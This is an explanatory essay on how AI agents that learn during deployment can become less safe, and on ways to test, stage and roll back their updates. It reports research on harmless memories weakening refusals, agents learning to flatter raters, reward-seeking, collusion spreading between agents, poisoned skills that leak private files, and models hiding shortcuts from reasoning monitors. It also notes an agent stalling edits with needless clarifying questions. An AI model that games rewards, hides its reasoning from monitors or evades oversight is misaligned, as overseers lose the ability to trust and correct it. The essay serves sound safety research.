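Before release, a developer can choose what a model trains on and remove tasks that reward cheating. An agent that learns on the job gets its training from the work itself. The LessWrong post compares this to people at work, where staff who bill by the hour may become less honest about their time and salespeople may get better at manipulation.

An agent can become less safe even when it learns only from harmless tasks. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents memories of harmless tasks only, then tested them with harmful requests. On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the harmful requests without these memories and 50% with them. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 17% to 23%. All seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks, although their weights stayed the same.

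A longer prompt can also make a model less reliable, so the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38% and Claude's 17%, almost the same as without memories, so the content of the memories caused the change. In tests where agents kept adding memories, the rates rose early, and no model's rate returned to its starting level.

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the content of the memories, which describe how to get things done but rarely when to stop. In most of the cases they examined, a memory supplied either a general routine or a step that was harmless in its original setting, such as lighting something in a house. In other cases, which made up as many as 39% for one model on the household benchmark, the memory only corrected formatting errors that had kept the agent from finishing. These cases are a gain in competence, because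 the agent may have been just as willing to carry out the request before.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, use the term misevolution for self-improvement that changes an agent in harmful ways nobody intended. They tested a coding agent that had summarised strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests that ended in a successful attack rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and not as rules raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

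Models' safety scores also declined when their weights were updated by training on coding problems they wrote and solved themselves. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Improving an agent's procedures can also make it less safe, even when the change looks harmless. Shao and colleagues let a program search for a better sequence of steps for coding tasks. The best one it found was to generate three answers and combine them. The combining step favoured the most complete answer, which for a harmful request can be the most harmful one. The refusal rate dropped from 36.3% to 5.6%.

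Some of what researchers describe as lost alignment may be a habit carried into the wrong situation. In Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025), *Alignment Tipping Process*, an agent earns 1.2 points for solving an easy maths problem and 5 for a hard one. Using a coding tool costs 0.7 points, and reasoning without it costs 0.2. On easy problems that the agent would solve anyway, skipping the tool saves half a point. On a hard problem, the tool is worth using if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points, since

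$$5 \times 0.10 = 0.7 - 0.2$$

One model had been trained to use a maths tool. Over five rounds of experience with easy problems, its use of the tool on hard problems fell from 57.3% to 17.2%, and its accuracy on them fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. The agent learned to rely less on the tool, which was correct for easy problems, but it did the same on hard problems, where it needed the tool. This was a failure, but using a maths tool is not a safety rule, and the agent may have been pursuing the same goal throughout.

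### Learning to win approval

A deployed agent can easily collect user approval, but approval is an unreliable measure of good work. Kongsilp's simulated customers, for example, thanked an agent after it had failed to complete their requests.

Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered its actions and the ratings they received. They tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that it had recently received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund and had begun to associate refunds with high ratings. Ten queries give only a rough measure of how much the agent changed, but the logs make the cause fairly clear.

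The researchers also wrote 40 artificial histories in which some shortcut had earned good ratings. In one case, a medical agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases. Without the histories, no model did. The test shows that a biased memory can lead to harmful behaviour, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would develop one, because the researchers wrote the histories themselves.

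In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent learned to help a student hide that an AI had written their homework. A language model played the student and asked for a revision whenever an answer contained bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI writing. The student never mentioned this preference in the first message of a session, so an acceptable first answer showed that the agent had already learned it. The researchers counted the preference as learned after three such sessions in a row.

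| Training set-up | Sessions needed with weight updates | Sessions needed with Mem0's text memory |
|---|---|---|
| Student and two other users together | 11.6 | 13.6 |
| Student alone | 19.2 | 13.4 |

The two other users were a teaching assistant who graded the homework and a teacher who commented on it. The same weights served both the student hiding the AI's help and the people assessing the result. The LessWrong post cites this as an example of training an agent in an environment with poor incentives. The incentives were poor, but the experiment measured only writing style, so it doesn't show that the agent became more willing to deceive anyone. A user might also want plain formatting for good reasons.

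In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Automated tests and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off.

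This was an ordinary release, so OpenAI could restore an earlier version and had one change to investigate. If thousands of agents each learned from their own users' ratings, the same fault could develop in many of them at different times, and investigators couldn't use the date of a single release to tell when it began.

### What reinforcement learning selects for

Flattery can spread in training even if the reward never measures it, as long as flattering answers tend to score well for other reasons. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in how common a trait is equals

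$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

Here z is 1 for an attempt that shows the trait and 0 otherwise, and w is how strongly training favours that attempt. Suppose half of an agent's attempts include flattery, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the rest. If training favours attempts in proportion to their success, the covariance is 0.025 and the average of w is 0.55, so flattery rises to about 54.5% of attempts in one round. If the success rates stay the same, it reaches 86% after ten rounds.

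In the paper's toy experiment, the researchers rewarded actions only for their quality. A separate trait became more common when they linked it to high quality and less common when they linked it to low quality. A trait that never appeared in any action couldn't spread, even if it would have scored well.

More varied training may favour reward-seeking, a worrying trait in which a model tries to give its grader whatever the grader rewards. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Their framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. If training covers 100 kinds of task, a trick that works in one kind is reinforced only there, while working out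 what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of them.

*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking comes to dominate if training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first. This matters for agents that train on the work they do in deployment, because that work is very varied, but for these agents the result is still only a prediction.

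To measure reward-seeking, researchers have to distinguish pleasing the grader from serving the user. A model that learns its grader prefers a certain coding style might adopt it to please the grader, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that the model might instead have concluded that users like that style too. The study therefore trained models on invented documents in which the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, then checked which preference each model followed.

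In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more reward-seeking, but a released model also goes through safety training, which may change the result.

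*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a LessWrong post from December 2026, describes an attempt to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. One small replication on another model doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence that this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

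Training can also be hard to predict because small early differences grow. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a model with 2 billion parameters for 600 steps on rewards it chose itself, from 0 to 9. All 60 runs started from the same model, and they were split evenly between two slightly different rating prompts. The resulting models behaved differently from one another. Some claimed to have feelings, one became a Party loyalist, and one praised its own answer instead of writing one. Zhong calls this mostly a toy project, and real agents get at least some feedback from the world. Still, the result suggests that testing one learning agent may reveal little about how another will behave, even if the two started out identical.

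### Reflection whose conclusions last

An agent's behaviour can also change because it learns something new about the world. Seth Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, gives the example of an agent that values being helpful and honest to people. If it concludes that some AI systems count as people and saves that belief, it will apply the same values very differently. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after learning where meat comes from.

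Reflection might change the values themselves. The LessWrong post uses researcher Richard Ngo's idea of value systematization, in which an agent comes to see its various values as special cases of a simpler, broader one. Some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism in this way, deciding that they cared about welfare all along. The results can be admirable, such as concern for animals, or monstrous, such as a plan to end suffering by ending life.

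For this to change a deployed agent's goals, four things have to happen.

1. The agent has to question its goals. The post expects conflicts to prompt this, for example when being helpful would mean being dishonest. Some developers also encourage it. Anthropic's published constitution for Claude expresses the hope that Claude will examine its core values and endorse them.
2. The agent has to reach a conclusion that changes what it values. The evidence for this is mostly an analogy with human philosophers.
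3. It has to save the conclusion, which agents with memory files can already do.
4. It has to act on what it saved. Experiments show that saved text can change an agent's behaviour, but they mostly tested routines and ratings, not conclusions about values.

Critics question the first step because an agent can think about how to achieve a goal without asking whether the goal is worthwhile, and developers may build agents that don't question their instructions. The post's reply is that planning involves questioning subgoals, so a capable agent will at least have the skill. This is a fair point, but the agent may not use that skill on its highest goals. According to the post, several other researchers disagree with its view.

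In 2025, Herd had little direct evidence for this idea. He cited reports of chatbots that called themselves Nova, claimed to be self-aware and said they wanted to survive, but he had not examined the reports closely and described the evidence as anecdotal. He proposed testing the idea in simple text environments, where an agent can form new beliefs without being very competent. He also thought reflection could have good results, because an agent that makes its values more coherent may settle on good ones.

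### Spread between agents

Agents that work for the same organisation may share a memory so that they don't all have to learn the same lesson. If one agent finds the build flag and records it in a shared file, the others can use it without searching, but a bad lesson would spread just as easily.

Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that some goals are especially likely to spread through the memories agents write. An agent that wants long-term influence has a reason to write memories that give later agents the same goal, while an agent that only wants to finish its task doesn't. A system that starts out aligned, or schemes only occasionally, could therefore come to scheme consistently.

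The argument depends on at least one agent having such a goal and on other agents adopting what it writes. In the cases that the LessWrong post cites, some chatbot personas persuaded users to post prompts that brought out the same persona in other conversations. Those cases show that a persona can spread between conversations with users' help, but not that it would take over a shared memory.

Han and colleagues tested whether a strategy could spread directly from one agent to another. Eight agents played three rounds of a game in which each chose whether to collude. If enough agents colluded, each colluder's capital grew by 20%, but if too few did, it shrank by 20%. Agents that didn't collude kept what they had. After each round, every agent saw what the others had done and the outcome.

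Training agents against collusion lowered the initial rate of collusion. When success required four colluders, the rate fell from 76.8% among untrained agents to 35.7% with the more effective training method. But when two or four colluders were enough, early successes led more agents to join. In one run, the number of colluders rose from five to seven to all eight. When success required six or eight, early failures discouraged agents, and the rate often fell almost to zero. Shared experience can therefore spread good behaviour as well as bad, depending on which is rewarded. The agents copied a strategy that made them richer, which is much simpler than adopting another agent's long-term goal.

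A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that it doesn't discuss wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The authors agreed that they should have mentioned it, but noted that wireheading could also happen in ordinary training. Learning in deployment makes it more likely if the agent can reach the system that scores it, or learns enough about that system to influence it.

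### Deliberate corruption

Anyone who can influence what a deployed agent experiences may be able to influence what it learns. An early example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company released on Twitter in March 2016 and took offline within a day, after users got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. Some of the worst messages came from a feature that repeated whatever users told it to say, so Tay's failure was only partly due to learning.

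An attack on a current agent can affect later sessions. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied agents that save successful procedures as reusable skills. An attacker might ask for a project set-up routine that also sends private files to an outside address. If the agent saves the whole routine, a later user who asks only for the normal set-up may have private files leaked too.

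Each of their 25 test sequences had 21 tasks. An attacker with no access to the stored skills or to anyone else's tasks wrote nine of them. Another nine were related but harmless, and the last three were harmless tasks run in a new session, with everything cleared except the skills. The researchers had checked that an agent without saved skills did these harmless tasks safely, so any later harm had to come from what the agent had saved.

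Researchers tested 21 combinations of an agent and a learning method, all with the same language model. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in a new session. Learning made agents better at harmless tasks in 15 combinations, but it increased the harm done on an attacker's tasks in 17. A developer who compared learning methods only by their usefulness would miss this increase in harm.

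An attack succeeds only if the agent saves an unsafe procedure as a skill, retrieves it for a later task, and follows it. Mao and colleagues built SafeEvolve, a defence that acts at the first two stages. When the agent saves a skill, one model looks for unsafe parts and another deletes or narrows them without adding any text. When a later task needs a skill, the system weighs each skill's usefulness against its risk. It also retires skills that have caused harm.

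| OpenClaw agent in the new session | Without the defence | With SafeEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that retrieved an unsafe skill | 35.3% | 8.7% |
| Tasks that ended in harm | 21.3% | 4.0% |

The agent retrieved about three quarters fewer unsafe skills, which seems to explain most of the improvement. But the defence removed some steps that later tasks needed. A version that tests repaired skills on harmless tasks kept the agent's usefulness within 1.3 percentage points of the undefended agent's while reducing harm by 16 points.

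Agents can also pick up corrupted tools from outside. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.28% of the time. When instructed to check whether each project was safe, it refused 69% of the time.

Weight updates give attackers another way to manipulate an agent. A provider can screen a customer's complete training dataset all at once, but an attacker who talks to a learning agent can supply the same material one harmless-looking example at a time. According to the LessWrong post, an agent could also learn dangerous information that its developer had deliberately left out of the original training data.

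### Text and weights compared

A memory file is easier to inspect and correct than weights, although developers may be able to interpret some weight changes. A monitor can check what the agent kept as well as what it saw. One commenter on the LessWrong post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember is harder to fake than what it says, so the file may also reveal something about the agent's priorities.

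Reading an agent's memories offers less protection than it seems to. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the agents became less safe even though every memory came from a harmless task. A reviewer who checked each memory separately could have approved them all. The danger came from the memories' overall emphasis on getting things done, which shows up only in how the agent behaves when they are in its prompt.

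A more reliable advantage of text is that it can be deleted. If an agent's weights haven't changed, removing all its memories restores the model that its developer tested. Shao and colleagues applied safety training after self-training, but it only partly repaired the weights, so a developer would need a saved copy of the original weights to undo the change fully. Text also changed behaviour more abruptly in their experiments. The refund agent changed after one highly rated mistake, while the self-trained models declined over many steps. A slow decline gives a developer more time to notice it, if someone keeps testing.

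According to the LessWrong post, learning is most dangerous when nobody can read the changes and nothing limits how far they can take the agent from the tested version. The post describes companies as somewhat unlikely to release such agents to the public, especially if readable memory is good enough for most office jobs. It predicts more pressure to release them if open models learn much better without those limits, or if difficult research turns out to require lasting changes to weights.

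One disadvantage of text is that it is easier to copy than weights. If everything an agent has learned is in a few files, the agent could pass on its personality and goals by starting another agent with the same files, without stealing any weights. The paper still favours text, because it treats goals spreading through a shared memory that nobody can read as the greater concern.

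## Testing, limiting and reversing updates

Developers usually do their safety work last, training a model to behave well and testing it after they have built up its abilities. If the model is frozen at release, nothing it encounters afterwards can undo that work. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this the last-mover advantage. Developers lose it when an agent keeps learning, because the agent can save a note like "when tests block a build, skip them" to its memory after the final check.

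### Why tests before release assume a fixed model

Developers report safety tests in a model card, which describes one version of a model. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for example, the company ran every evaluation on a near-final version. That version probably differed little from the final one, but when an agent keeps learning after release, the gap between the tested version and the one in use can grow every day.

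Stephanie Chan argues in the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (CoLLAS 2025, updated February 2026) that current safety evaluations are too expensive to run continually, and that the reinforcement learning that aligns a model is too large a part of its training for developers to keep redoing it. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company has its own model, which updates every minute, producing 720,000 new versions a day in total. If testing each version took an hour, 30,000 tests would have to be running at any moment. If each model updated once a night instead, about 21 would be enough, so most of the testing load comes from how often the models change.

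A model that faces the same tests repeatedly may adapt to them, especially if the results feed into what it learns. Chan suggests metamorphic tests, which check that irrelevant changes to a situation don't affect the model's behavior. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night. This stays true even after the laws change, so testers don't need a new list of right answers. Chan also suggests probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity while it works. They perform about as well as language models that classify its outputs, but use a fraction of the compute. Chan notes that researchers had not yet tried these methods on continual learning, and expects them to be insufficient alone.

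Accumulated memory is harder to deal with, because more money may not help. Testers can automatically put a new model through thousands of scenarios, but a new model lacks the notes an agent builds up over six months of use. They could write an artificial memory of the same size, but Alex Mallen objects, and the LessWrong post repeats, that they would struggle to reproduce the chains of cause and effect in a real one. For example, the coding agent might skip tests on a prototype, receive praise, record the lesson, apply it to a second project and then record that it worked there too. Each entry depends on the one before, and someone writing a memory from scratch would be unlikely to think of that sequence.

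Developers could instead test agents at intervals during deployment, which is expensive, or test them without realistic memories and hope the results carry over. The post expresses cautious optimism about the second option for agents whose learning is bounded and stored as text. That seems too optimistic, given that memories of harmless tasks made GPT-4o carry out harmful requests more often.

### Six steps for releasing an update

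Software companies often release ordinary changes in stages, and a developer could treat what an agent learns in the same way.

1. Propose: the agent saves its note, or the training system saves new weights, as a candidate that no user receives yet.
2. Screen: a person or another model checks the candidate for dangerous content.
3. Test: the developer runs the candidate on tasks the agent used to complete and on requests it ought to refuse.
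4. Release to a few: a small share of users get the update.
5. Monitor: the developer compares their sessions with everyone else's.
6. Roll back: if something goes wrong, the developer restores the last good version.

While an update is held back as a candidate, the agent can't use its lesson in later sessions, but can still use the lesson in the current session, where it is part of the context.

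**Screening** works best on text. A reviewer who reads the note about skipping tests can delete it or limit it to the prototype. But reviewing notes one at a time can miss a set that is harmful only in combination. When an update changes the model's weights, a reviewer can read the training data if there isn't too much of it, but can't read what the model learned from it. A program can measure how much the weights changed, but not whether the model has become more careless.

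Testing can isolate the effect of a single memory entry. *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents* (2026) freezes an agent's memory partway through a sequence of tasks, then uses later tasks to compare the complete memory with a copy that lacks only one entry. Because the tasks come later, an entry gets no credit for the problem that produced it. In the database sequence, for example, the paper freezes the memory after question 30 and tests its entries on questions 31 to 40.

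Testing notes by removing one at a time takes many runs. With 200 notes and ten test tasks, one pass needs 2,010 runs (ten with the full memory and ten for each missing note), and the method repeats its comparisons because results vary. It can also miss harmful notes that duplicate each other. If two notes both recommend skipping tests, removing only one changes nothing, so both look harmless.

A developer can't remove one lesson from a set of weights, so tests have to compare whole versions. *Thomson* (2026), a report on continually training large models, points out that a model may forget exactly the abilities that tests of the new material don't cover. The tests therefore need to be broad and to measure change from the starting version.

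The choice of starting version for the comparison also matters, as it did for the simulated driving planners. Suppose each update makes a model 0.05 points worse at refusing harmful requests, and the test can detect only a drop of at least one point. If the developer compares each update only with the version before it, every update passes. After 100 updates, about three weeks at Cursor's fastest pace, the model is five points worse. Comparing each update with the version that went through the full safety tests would reveal the decline after about 20 updates.

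Scores alone can also give the wrong idea of what an agent has learned. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) follows an agent that converts databases from Oracle to PostgreSQL. The researchers saved its memory at intervals and ran each copy on the same fixed set of tests. Its score rose from 0.141 to 0.155, even though the memory contained only counter-examples and no verified successes until the last copy. The researchers could see this by reading the memory, which wouldn't be possible if the learning were stored in weights.

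Thorough testing also conflicts with fast learning. Jackson and colleagues want to train Composer on data from the current version, or one very close to it, because older data makes training harder and is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Their five-hour cycle makes this possible. A week of safety tests on each version would take as long as 33 cycles, so Cursor runs quicker checks and relies on live users to reveal the remaining problems.

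**Releasing to a few users** first catches common faults that the tests missed, but can miss rare ones. Suppose an agent handles 100,000 sessions a day and 1% of them get the update. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 sessions has a 9.5% chance of appearing in the first day's 1,000 updated sessions. The developer would need about 30,000 updated sessions, or a month, for a 95% chance of seeing it. Staged release works for shared weights and for a playbook that many agents share, but not for personal notes, since a note in one user's memory file affects only that user.

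**Monitoring** has to cover problems that users don't complain about. When Cursor's Composer model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, each question was reasonable on its own. Cursor caught the problem because it tracked how often the model edited code, and that rate was falling steeply. Tracking rates makes slow changes easier to spot than rare ones. A monitor can also read a memory file directly, whereas changes in weights show up mainly in behaviour.

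**Rolling back** is easiest with text. *Continual Learning in Token Space* lists what developers can do with text memories: save versions, compare them, restore an old one, delete an entry or start a separate branch. If the note about skipping tests is harmful, the developer can remove it and keep everything else, although later notes may already build on it. Restoring old weights is just as quick if the developer has kept a copy, but it also discards every later lesson. If Cursor found a fault 20 updates after it appeared, going back would lose about four days of learning.

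Rolling back an update does not undo what the agent did while the update was active. The payment code that it shipped without tests stays in use until somebody finds it. Records from those sessions may also be in the next batch of training data, and unless they are removed, the agent may learn the same behavior again.

### Bounded and legible updates

An update is bounded if it can change an agent only by a limited amount from the tested version, and legible if a person or a monitor can read and understand it. According to the LessWrong post, both properties are matters of degree, and updates with neither are the most dangerous.

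Limiting the size of each update isn't enough, because many small steps in the same direction can take a model far from the version that was tested. The limit has to apply to the total distance from that version. Distance is also a crude measure of danger, since a modest amount of training can evidently undo a lot of alignment work. Chan mentions that the researcher Jack Morris turned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b back into something like a base model, which continues text without behaving as an assistant, just by training it on a small collection of web text. Chan asks instead whether a network could have a protected core of values while its other beliefs change with experience, an idea borrowed from the philosopher W. V. Quine. Nobody yet knows how to separate the two, or how to make sure that the right values are in the core.

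Legible updates aren't necessarily bounded either. The note about skipping tests is perfectly clear, and it changes how the agent handles every project.

*Implications of continual learning for LLM agents*, the introduction to the same LessWrong sequence, suggests putting safety-critical learning into text and other learning into weights. The text would be updated through prompt optimisation, in which a program rewrites the agent's instructions in response to its results. This is a research proposal with no results yet. Its weak point is deciding which lessons are critical to safety. "Finish the build quickly" looks like a lesson about productivity, but lessons of that sort made agents less safe in the experiments with harmless memories.

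For agents whose weights do change, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests a small amount of character training before each daily redeployment, in a loop similar to Composer's. Character training teaches a model a consistent set of values and habits. *A list of research directions in character training* describes one method, in which developers write a constitution for the model. A stronger model with the constitution in its prompt serves as a teacher. The model being trained then trains on its own answers to questions about the constitution and on conversations about it between two copies of itself.

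Jackson and colleagues' loop contains no such step. Their results, including a 10.3% fall in response time and small gains in how long edits lasted, show only that a company can retrain, check and redeploy a model several times a day, not that repeated character training would keep the model's values stable.

The evidence on repairing models is mixed at best. Safety training only partly restored the self-trained models in Shao and colleagues' experiments. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Rao and colleagues put models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment and concluded that the evidence for such repairs is less robust than earlier papers had reported. A September 2026 LessWrong post, cited in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), reports that character training can reduce reward hacking but also make it harder to detect. Daily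 character training could therefore improve a model's test results faster than its actual behaviour.

### How training can make text less informative

Legible text is useful only while it reflects what the agent is doing, and training can accidentally weaken that connection. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a small Google training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

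Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have detected 89 at the start and 80 at the end.

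In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. The penalty is therefore the likely cause, but one small run of each kind can't show how large the effect would be elsewhere. OpenAI's 2025 study *CoT Monitoring* found a similar danger. Adding a monitor of the model's reasoning to the reward made agents behave better under light training, but with more training they learned to hide their intentions.

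Anthropic has made the same mistake as Google. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that such errors give a misleading picture of how well aligned current models are, and that the problem could carry over to later models if developers use these models' reasoning to start their training. It adds that Anthropic's risk report doesn't rely much on readable reasoning.

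An agent's notes are also text that a monitor reads, so the same thing could plausibly happen to them. Suppose a company trains its coding agent on each day's work and lowers the reward whenever a reviewer finds a note about skipping tests. The agent can avoid the penalty by running the tests, or by skipping them and leaving that out of its notes. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, shows when the second option earns more reward. If breaking a rule gains 1 point and the penalty is 5, but the monitor detects only one violation in ten, the expected penalty is half a point, which is less than the gain.

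A reward can make a model's notes harder to read even if it has nothing to do with safety. *Prosaic Continual Learning* proposes rewarding a model for memories that help with later tasks and penalising their length so that they fit in the context window. It acknowledges that this might push the model to write notes too dense for people to follow easily.

The cautious design lets a reviewer block or delete a note but keeps the verdict out of the training signal. This reduces the pressure on notes to evade review but doesn't remove it. If the agent rewrites rejected notes until one passes, the surviving notes will be those the reviewer doesn't recognise as harmful, even if the weights never change. Notes are easier to oversee than reasoning in one respect, because they are useful only if a later session can understand them. An agent that leaves a lesson out of its notes loses it, unless the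 lesson has also entered its weights.

### What the laboratories commit to

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July is built around Risk Reports and sets rules for their timing, contents and external review. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also discusses unreleased models and describes a review before a model goes into internal use. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version replaced that commitment, so the current policy is looser than the original in this respect.

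Anthropic has since paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company's chief executive announced the pause on November 30, 2026, to let safety and security measures keep up. If the pause lasts, customers can't count on frequent upgrades to make up for what their agents fail to learn, so memory files will matter more.

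In 2025 Google carried out a full safety review of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because of "exceptional differences" from earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* allows for new evaluations as the company revises the model. A trigger based on exceptional differences suits large releases. But an agent that changes a little every day may never differ that much from the previous day's version, so it would again have to be compared with the last version that had a full review.

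After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update in 2025, OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems such as deception as reasons to block a launch, and would add a trial phase for volunteers. These changes address the fault that its earlier tests missed, but they still apply at launch. All three companies' measures are organised around models and releases, and it isn't obvious what checks a new line in a customer's memory file would trigger.

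### Faster repairs and readable memories

Learning after release can also make an agent safer. When a frozen model misbehaves in an untested situation, its developer often adds a sentence to its standing instructions and waits for the next version. A developer that can retrain a deployed model could correct the behaviour itself, perhaps within hours. Cursor used retraining to correct Composer's tricks for avoiding penalties. Jackson and colleagues regard each trick as a bug report, and argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Their argument applies only to faults that users notice. The LessWrong post also leaves open whether methods that teach new skills well will teach better conduct equally well.

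Readable memories let monitors trace an agent's behavior to something it learned earlier, which they can't do with a frozen model that has no such memories. A monitor that reads only the current session may detect that the agent skipped a test but not find the reason. If it can also read the memory file, it can find the note that led the agent to skip the test, the project the note came from and its date. Memories stored as numbers could also provide some of this information if each corresponds to a known piece of text.

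An honest agent with a detailed record of its past could also explain its actions more accurately. Some developers train models to confess to misbehaviour, but a model can't report accurately on what it did if it no longer has the record. Harnesses often delete a model's reasoning after it answers, and the start of a long session may be gone by the time anyone asks about it.
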